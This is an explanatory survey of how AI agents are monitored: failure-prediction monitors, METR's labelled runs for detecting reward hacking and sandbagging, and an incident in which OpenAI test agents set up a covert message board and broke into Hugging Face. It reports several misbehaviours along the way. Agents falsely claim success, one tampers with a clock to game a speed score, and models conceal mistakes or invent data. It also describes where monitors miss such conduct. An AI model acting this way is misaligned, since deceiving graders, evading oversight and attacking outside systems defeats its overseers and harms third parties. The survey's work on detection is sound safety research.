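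A developer can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and on what it infers is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested affected an actual choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

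Simulated deployment reduces the problem for now, but the evidence for this comes from models that the researchers had no reason to think were hiding anything. A more capable model might notice a subtle flaw in a simulated tool and not reveal it. Checking that the model behaved the same way in simulation and in real use would require records from real use, which exist only after the model is released.

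### What real use adds

Developers therefore keep measuring after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. In November, Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

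Real conversations can also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the code deleted entire rows of data. The approach suits failures that annoy or upset people, so it would probably have been much less useful for catching the flattery of the GPT-4o update, which many users enjoyed.

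A long-running agent can do a great deal before anybody reacts, so developers have less room to learn from failures after the fact. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole trajectories before it let a limited group use the model again.

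## Can an agent's risk of failure be tracked while it works?

A running score estimates after every step how likely an agent's run is to fail. An operator could use it to notice when a particular agent, forty steps into a job, starts repeating actions without making progress, which a failure rate estimated before release can't show because it is an average over many runs.

An agent can fail at its task or do harm, and a score for one is a poor guide to the other. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 runs of retail customer-service agents against five rules, such as sending a refund only to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. The agents broke at least one rule in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 successful ones. Violations were more common in failed runs, but even a perfect predictor of task failure would have missed 21 of the 40 runs with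 a violation.

### What the agent's own report is worth

Asking the agent is the easiest way to find out how a run went, but it may claim success when it has failed. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. The agent scored 82.9 on average, compared with 72.4 for people. It fell short of a full solution on 71 tasks, and in 64 of those runs it finished by claiming success. Six of the other seven ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

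The agent's claims of success carried almost no information about whether it had succeeded. It solved 80.3% of all the tasks, and 80.7% of the tasks it claimed to have solved. Claims by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model, were slightly more informative. That model solved 32.1% of all tasks and 44.9% of those it claimed to have solved, so more than half of its claims were still false.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, but the agent often mentioned difficulties in its reasoning that it left out of its final report. In one failed run it noted that it had been going in circles, and in another it noted that it should declare the task infeasible, yet it marked both tasks as done. The agent remarked on being stuck or changing approach in 83% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones, so a single remark is weak evidence of failure.

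Asking an agent for a numerical confidence rating works better than asking it whether the job is done. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions using web search and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The ratings were far too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of runs succeeded, so an operator would have to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities. They also ranked runs reliably only at the end, when the agent had already finished its work.

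### Estimating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts harm. An expert first defines what counts as unsafe. In the household example, a robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no conditions describe the situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state.

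ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows another in records of past runs. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, so that change gets a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The household version adds one to the count of every change the expert allows, so that possible changes missing from the records don't get a probability of zero.

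The chain gives the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, however many steps away it is. Suppose there is a normal state and a warning state. From the normal state, the agent enters the warning state with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes safely. From the warning state, it reaches an unsafe state with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to normal. The two risks then satisfy

risk(normal) = 0.1 × risk(warning)

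risk(warning) = 0.3 + 0.7 × risk(normal)

Solving these gives about 3.2% in the normal state and 32% in the warning state. Both are slightly higher than the risks from the direct routes alone (3% and 30%), because an agent that returns to normal can still become unsafe later. ProbGuard raises an alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would raise an alarm in the warning state, where that chance is 68%, but not in the normal state, where it is 97%.

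Wang and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on seven scenarios, each ending in a collision or a traffic violation. They learned each chain from 30 runs. The driving software uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model, so the results may not apply to language-model agents. The table gives the average warning time in the shortest, median and longest of the seven scenarios.

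| Alarm threshold (chance of staying safe) | Safe runs flagged | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s |
| 50% | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s |
| 70% | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s |

The alarm came before the violation in every scenario. The longest lead, 38.7 seconds, is no evidence that the monitor can predict violations, because at the threshold that produced it, the monitor also flagged every safe run. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, too late for a person to intervene. The safe runs came from just six scenarios, so the false-alarm rate of zero is itself uncertain.

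The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
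| Add a warning to its prompt | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the harm, but it also prevented the agent from finishing more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Much of the safety therefore came from the agent doing very little. The risk estimates were more useful when ProbGuard passed them to the agent as a warning, although unsafe runs were then more common.

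The probabilities are only as good as the expert's list of conditions. A Markov chain ignores how the agent arrived at its current state, so a robot that has already abandoned the stove twice gets the same score as one that never has, unless the expert adds a condition to record it. The expert also has to anticipate what could go wrong, which is feasible for stoves and traffic lights but much harder for an agent with access to a company's computers. ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee that its probabilities will probably be within 10 percentage points of the truth, but the guarantee requires at least 185 recorded runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states describe the situation adequately.

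### Predicting failure within a few steps

PrefixGuard learns from finished runs labeled only as successes or failures, and it needs no definition of an unsafe state. It predicts whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. For training, each step is labeled using the run's outcome. If a run failed at step 20 and the horizon is three steps, the run is labeled at risk from step 17 onward. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled at risk.

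A language model works out once how to divide each benchmark's records into fields such as the tool, its arguments and its result. After that, the monitor makes no calls to a language model. It converts each step into word frequencies, sorts it into one of 16 or 32 learned types of event, and feeds these to a small recurrent network, which keeps a summary of the run so far and updates the estimated risk of failure after each step.

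Huang and colleagues trained and tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks covering websites, customer service, command-line work and a mixture of other tasks, with records from 17 kinds of agent and 39 models. They set the alarm threshold on successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Averaged over the horizons, the detection rate ranged from 56% to 93% depending on the benchmark, and the first alarm came with 15% to 39% of the run left. Older methods from business-process monitoring and computer-log analysis sometimes detected as many failures, but their alarms came with only 3% to 12% of the run left. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model with no special training for the task, ranked unfinished runs far less accurately than PrefixGuard.

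A longer horizon gave earlier alarms but sometimes missed more failures. It labels many steps as at risk when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which makes the training signal noisier. The operator therefore has to weigh earlier warning against a lower detection rate.

PrefixGuard can also help explain an alarm. It groups event histories with similar risks into a diagram of between 5 and 32 states on average, which keeps about 91% of the network's ranking performance. In one example, two agents trying to restore a customer's picture messaging began the same way. The successful agent checked the phone's network mode and changed it. The other called an unavailable tool and kept repeating repairs while the phone stayed on 2G. PrefixGuard first raised an alarm at step 13 of 20, and the diagram shows where the two runs diverged.

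Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents. This gap matters because a monitor that has seen other runs of the same task may partly be recognising the task.

### Limiting false alarms without examples of failure

A new agent may have few recorded failures to learn from. CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop agent, sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs. This is possible because a false alarm is an alarm on a successful run.

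At each step, CURA combines six signals into a score. They include how often the agent has recently talked about changing approach, how many tokens it has written, how unusual its pace is compared with successful runs, and how far the next screen differs from what those runs would predict. The monitor then accumulates the scores:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + step score − 0.5)

If the first five step scores are 0.2, 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 3.5, the values of W after each step are 0, 1, 3, 1 and 4. The effect of one odd step on W soon fades, but a long run of troubled steps keeps adding to it. CURA raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold.

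To choose the threshold, the researchers apply the monitor to successful runs that they didn't use to build it. They start with a very high threshold and lower it for as long as a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is within the limit. For example, with 100 successful runs and a limit of 10%, a threshold passes only if it produces four or fewer false alarms, because with ten the true rate could easily be above 10%. This margin is why the actual false-alarm rates in the table are below the limits.

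| False-alarm limit | Actual false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, CURA flagged about 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, so roughly three in five alarms were correct. Relaxing the limit shortens the median warning, because CURA tends to catch the additional failures with little warning.

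Much of the signal comes from failing runs being long. When Kumar and colleagues scored completed runs, their full set of signals reached an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the number of tokens alone, a difference that could be due to chance. CURA did better during the run. In a stricter test with a 10% limit, it detected 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm based on tokens or on the number of steps. With a 5% limit, it was no better than counting tokens.

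The monitor rarely detected quick, confident mistakes. It detected 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on tasks with documents or the media player. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about formatting, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual.

The false-alarm limit does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, and it holds only while successful runs resemble those in the calibration set. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers replaced the planning model with a stronger one, so a developer would need to recalibrate after each such upgrade. The limit also does not stop an agent from deliberately avoiding the behaviours CURA is designed to detect.

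### Detecting a failing run or a hard task

Researchers disagree about how early a warning can come. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with CURA's, reported strong signals near the start. They studied customer-service conversations where both the agent and a simulated user can use tools. At each step, TRACER measures how improbable the chosen words were, whether the agent is repeating itself, whether a tool's result fits the action, and whether the user's reply fits the agent's message. It takes the highest of these as the step's risk and scores a run mainly by its worst steps, on the theory that one bad episode can ruin a conversation.

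With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, TRACER flagged 68% of failed airline runs and 97% of failed retail and telecom runs within the first fifth of the conversation. These percentages cover only failed runs, so a monitor that flagged every conversation at the first step would score 100%. The study gives no false-alarm rate alongside them.

TRACER's AUROC of 0.673 for whole retail runs with the same model suggests that there would be many false alarms. At that AUROC, any threshold that catches 97% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes, and would flag about 90% if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. This calculation is only a rough guide because the early-warning test applied its threshold to individual steps instead of whole runs, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 97% as evidence of reliable early warning.

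Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Doomed from the Start* because they accounted for the successful runs. They trained activation probes to predict failure in three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. In the crafting game, the AUROC for the largest model was 0.86 after one round. In the shop, the smallest model's failures were hard to predict after one round (0.59) but easy after three (0.90), while the third model's were close to unpredictable for the first two rounds. Scores based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, were barely better than chance in the first round.

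Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to end runs early, with a check in each of the first six rounds. Each check can stop some runs that would have succeeded, and these mistakes can add up. If two checks each let 98% of such runs continue, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs but only 96% when they stop different ones. The researchers therefore tuned the thresholds together so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded passed every check. This saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and environment. A strict guarantee requires many more examples. To certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs would pass every check, a developer needs 299 successful runs, even if the checks stop none of them.

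Li and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about research agents. Halfway through a run, neither the agents' stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. When the run was 90% complete, all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help.

Their explanation is that research agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one successful run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues and found the right person. The early figures applied to searches it later abandoned. Across the study, confidence was only weakly related to the outcome before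 the last change of direction and became steadily more informative afterwards.

A more fundamental objection is that a predictor may detect which tasks are hard without detecting which runs are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs, and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives the same score to all ten attempts at a task, so an operator can't use it to decide which of them to stop.

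Most published figures could have this problem because they pool runs from many tasks. In the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC were between runs on different tasks or by different agents. They therefore also compared successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task. The table shows their results on about 80,000 programming runs by three Llama 3 models.

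| Information used | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC, same agent and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the task, without seeing the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On another collection of 67,000 runs, by the more capable Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC stayed at chance through 20 turns. Two monitors from other research groups and probes on the hidden states of two open models were similarly weak early on. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs helped the agent solve more tasks only if the same-task AUROC at the fifth turn reached a threshold that ranged from 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

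This objection applies to several of the results above. Kumar and colleagues ran their agent once on each task, so we can't tell from CURA's figures whether it detected hard tasks or bad runs. Records from the agent's initial check of the task, before it had taken any action that could go wrong, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 on a customer-service benchmark. On the same benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that an agent's failure rate on other attempts at the same task typically predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.86. The agents differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but knowing how hard the tasks were would be enough to produce scores as high as TRACER's.

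Ruan's probes may be a partial exception. The researchers tested each probe only on tasks it had not trained on, so it could not have memorised which were hard. It might still have recognised general signs of difficulty, such as a long recipe in the crafting game. The data contain four or eight attempts at each task, which would allow comparing attempts at the same task, but the researchers report an AUROC that pools the tasks. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.86 after one round could reflect signs that the model is already confused or signs that the recipe is too hard for it.

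How well failure can be predicted probably also depends on the agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found stronger run-level signals in weaker agents, and Ruan's models are very small by current standards. A small model may misread its instructions in the first round and never recover, whereas a more capable one has more opportunities to notice and correct a mistake. Good early warnings in small models are therefore only weak evidence that the same methods would work on the agents that developers most need to oversee.

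The kind of work may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that confidence was more informative halfway through command-line tasks, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. They suggest that an agent can abandon a web search without consequences, while its changes to files persist. That is plausible, but these figures also pool different tasks, and confidence may simply be lower on harder ones. The results for Qwen3-Coder show that programming tasks don't always provide an early signal about the run itself.

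"Early" means different things in these studies. TRACER's first fifth and Li's halfway point depend on the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Checks at fixed steps, such as the fifth turn, avoid this problem, but short runs have already ended by the later checks, so those checks cover a different mix of runs.

The findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Early scores often predict which runs will fail, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. These scores are useful for deciding which tasks to give to a stronger agent or watch more closely. There is much less evidence that a monitor can tell in the first few steps which of a capable agent's attempts at the same task will fail. Signals specific to a run tend to appear later, such as when an agent keeps repeating a repair that isn't working.

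### Early warning of harm

The dispute is entirely about task failure, and early warning of harm has been tested less. ProbGuard addresses harm where an expert can list the dangerous states. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a more ambitious measure, a single "viability index" from −1 to +1 of how close an agent is to breaking any of its constraints. The index compares evidence that the agent is acting competently with an estimate of risks that no single action reveals, including gradual changes in behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of individually harmless actions, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account.

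The index's recent trend can also be extended to predict when the agent will cross the line. If the index stood at 0.6 and fell by 0.02 with every action, it would reach zero after 30 more actions. Marín and Chaudhary provide software and work through two attack scenarios on paper, but they leave quantitative tests for later, so nobody knows how often these predictions would be right. The method can at best anticipate gradual deterioration, because an agent that deletes a database in one step after hours of normal work gives no earlier decline to extrapolate.

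## How well do AI monitors catch misbehaviour by deployed agents?

Predicting harm is difficult, but a monitor can also read the record of an agent's actions to look for misbehaviour that has already begun. The best AI monitors detect most cheating in collections of labelled runs. They are much less reliable when bad runs are rare, and they may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody described to them.

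### OpenAI's layered system

In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with a general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor examined an agent's tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. It reviewed each session after it had ended, so it could reveal damage but not stop it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system with more stages, which is meant to let people step in before an incident escalates:

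1. Activation probes check the agent's internal numerical states.
2. A model reviews the record of the run.
3. An agent investigates.
4. A further automated investigation goes deeper.
5. People respond.

A probe works on numbers that the agent produces anyway. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. To build a probe, developers collect runs labelled good or bad, record the activations, and fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for bad runs and low for good ones. The usual form is

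score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of their products and b is a constant. Take just two activations, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1. Activations of 2 and −1 give a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Activations of 0.5 and −1 give −0.75 and a score of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first would raise an alert.

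Running a probe costs almost nothing, whereas a reviewing model has to read the whole trajectory. If a full review costs 10 cents, reviewing a million runs costs $100,000. If a probe selects only 2% of the runs for review, the cost falls to $2,000, and the developer can afford a better reviewer.

The drawback is that whatever the probe misses never reaches the later layers, however capable they are. Probes can also transfer badly from one kind of failure to another, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried one on their own RLHF-trained model.

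A sensible precaution is to send the reviewer a random sample of the unflagged runs as well. Suppose the probe leaves 980,000 runs unflagged and the developer sends a random 9,800 of them to the reviewer. If five turn out to be bad, the probe has probably missed about 500 in all. With only five cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170, but without the sample the developer would have no estimate. Developers can also use the bad runs found in the sample to retrain the probe.

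In one case, most of the delay in stopping a misbehaving agent came after the monitoring system's alert. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

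OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents give a detection rate only for kinds of misbehaviour already found, so a high rate is little evidence that the monitors catch kinds nobody has noticed. An audit of current traffic can turn up new kinds, but only if the auditor recognises them. Simulated attacks can include things no agent has done yet, but they are limited to what the testers think to try.

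### Detection rates on labelled runs

To measure a detection rate, researchers need runs that people have already judged. The nonprofit METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these runs and judged that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort a test. METR measured its monitors only on the reviewed runs, because it estimated that 6% of the labels on the rest were wrong.

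The two most important behaviours were reward hacking, with 103 examples that had occurred without prompting, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. METR had found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or to sabotage its work. Mentions of these instructions often appeared in the model's reasoning, which would have made detection trivial, so METR used another model to edit them out.

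Each monitor was an ordinary model with a prompt. It received the transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in each so that it knew the task, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, and the best AUROC for sandbagging was 0.91. METR also reported that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. That rate produced about as many false alarms as METR's staff could check during an evaluation.

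When METR hid the agent's reasoning, monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but remained about equally good at detecting reward hacking. Reward hacking usually has to appear in the code, while a decision to underperform may appear only in the reasoning. However, few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so the evidence for the reward-hacking result is weak.

Some of the misbehaviour that monitors missed was obvious. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster altered the clock that the scoring program would read, so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, and its output stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

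A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with METR's prompt and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking in MALT but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to grade the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but the refusals suggest that organisations should check that a newer monitor will grade transcripts before switching to it.

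The improvement on reward hacking is encouraging, though METR had published about two thirds of MALT by then, and newer models may have been trained on it. The lack of improvement on sandbagging is harder to interpret because the examples were artificial. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that competent sandbagging could look exactly like an honest attempt by a weaker model. If so, no monitor could detect it from a single transcript, and catching it would require comparing the model's performance across many tasks.

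A monitor's detection rate also depends on the agent it is watching. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside an ordinary one, and a monitor had to detect the second task. Its accuracy varied with the relative strength of the monitor and agent models. The same monitor could therefore do worse against stronger agents than it did against those of 2025.

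### Telling cheating from honest failure

METR's headline figures compare misbehaviour with harmless runs. Misbehaviour is harder to identify in deployment, because honest failures are common and can look much like cheating. For example, an agent that reports a half-done job as finished may have gamed the check or simply made mistakes.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small test of this. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records. It could see its score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could raise the score by removing difficult orders or marking unfinished ones complete. An honest agent that recorded wrong quantities could also score higher than its work deserved. To tell these cases apart, Kezendirane replayed each run, reversed the suspected manipulation and checked whether the score fell.

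A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. Kezendirane gave each monitor one of two prompts. The narrow prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and the broad one covered any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad prompt | 4 | 0 |
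| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow prompt | 6 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 |

Depending on how the prompt was worded, the small monitor either missed most of the cheating or flagged most of the honest failures. The more capable Gemini model did better on the same evidence, but a program that checked for the two forbidden actions beat both. This is expected because the program's rules are close to the definition of cheating that Kezendirane used to label the runs. The result still suggests that developers should write rules for known cheats and reserve AI monitors for unknown ones.

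The Gemini monitor missed a cheat that nobody had listed. In scripted runs, an agent padded its list with extra orders and completed those, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 such runs and none of 25 more, even with the broad prompt. It usually described the padding accurately and then classified the run as an incomplete task. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 of those later runs and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. However, its explanations described events that had not happened, such as the removal of required orders. When Kezendirane gave the Llama monitor additional structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs.

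These numbers are rough because the experiment had only 14 attempts to cheat and used models far below the frontier. A stronger monitor might well make the connection that Gemini missed. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor can read an action correctly and fail to see why it matters. A longer or more detailed record won't help in that case.

### When misbehaviour is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% would overwhelm the people checking alerts in a large deployment. The same rate is manageable in a test, where it amounts to about 50 false alarms on MALT's 1,014 harmless runs.

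Suppose agents complete a million runs, of which 1,000 are bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad runs | 800 | 200 |
| 999,000 good runs | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Suppose a monitor checks one million runs, of which 1,000 are bad. If it catches 80% of the bad runs and falsely flags 1% of the others, it raises 10,790 alerts, and only about one in 13 comes from a bad run. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of work, and 200 bad runs would still go unnoticed. With METR's rates for reward hacking, 87% detection and 5% false alarms, the monitor would raise 870 true alerts and 49,950 false ones. Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off in their tests, where trying to catch every real problem produced more and more false alarms.

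A second reviewer can greatly reduce false alerts. If it examines the 10,790 alerts and performs as well as the first monitor, it will keep 640 of the true alerts and only about 100 of the false ones. Most of the remaining alerts are then real, which is a good argument for using a low-cost monitor first and more expensive investigators only on the runs it flags. But this calculation assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. An honest failure that looked like cheating to the first may well look like cheating to the second, especially if both are versions of the same model. Each layer also misses some bad runs, so the share caught here falls from 80% to 64%.

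Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can tolerate individual mistakes if researchers know how often the monitor makes them. They can then correct the share of runs flagged:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

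In the example, the monitor flags 1.079% of all runs. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 0.079%, and dividing that by 79% gives 0.1%, the true rate of misbehaviour, even though 12 in 13 alerts are false alarms.

When misbehaviour is rare, though, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.9% and not 1%, the same 1.079% would imply a true misbehaviour rate of 0.23%, more than twice as high. Few organisations will know their false-alarm rate to a tenth of a percentage point. The same error hardly matters when misbehaviour is common: if 20% of runs were bad, the estimate would move only from 20% to 20.1%.

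It is safer to have people check a random sample of the alerts. Checking 500 of the 10,790 would turn up about 37 bad runs, which implies about 800 among all the alerts. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives an estimate of 1,000 bad runs in total, give or take about 300. Checking the sample would take about 83 hours, compared with 1,800 for all the alerts. The estimate is accurate enough for a developer to tell whether a new model misbehaves several times as often as the last one, but most of the individual bad runs would remain unidentified. The estimate also depends on the detection rate, which nobody can measure for a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor never flags and the test collection doesn't contain.

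### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has called the break-in the most severe model-driven event of its kind to date. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

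OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

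About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. However, they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. There was no such grader, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the strings.

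The agents left abundant evidence in their reasoning and messages, so someone who read it would easily have recognised the misbehaviour. But a monitor that examines one run at a time may see only an agent asking for help with a hard problem, when the danger comes from hundreds of agents working together. An earlier wave of the same activity was noticed because of its volume, when the agents' traffic caused an outage in the software store on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its evaluations and replaced the store with a fresh copy. On 7 July it approved a restart of the experiments, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

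In September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some, models had concealed mistakes or invented missing data. The company blamed the incidents partly on its own security controls, which had failed to catch them, and partly on models advancing faster than it had expected. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly presents monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with alignment training, isolated environments and measures that block an action outright.

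### AI analysts and their errors

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident also used AI to review what agents had done. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens, and 1.2 million message board entries. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

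Wijk and colleagues say these analysts were often unreliable. The analysts made mistakes and poor judgement calls that the team did not notice for some time, and their long reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception or made the agents' coordination sound more impressive than it was. The team believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

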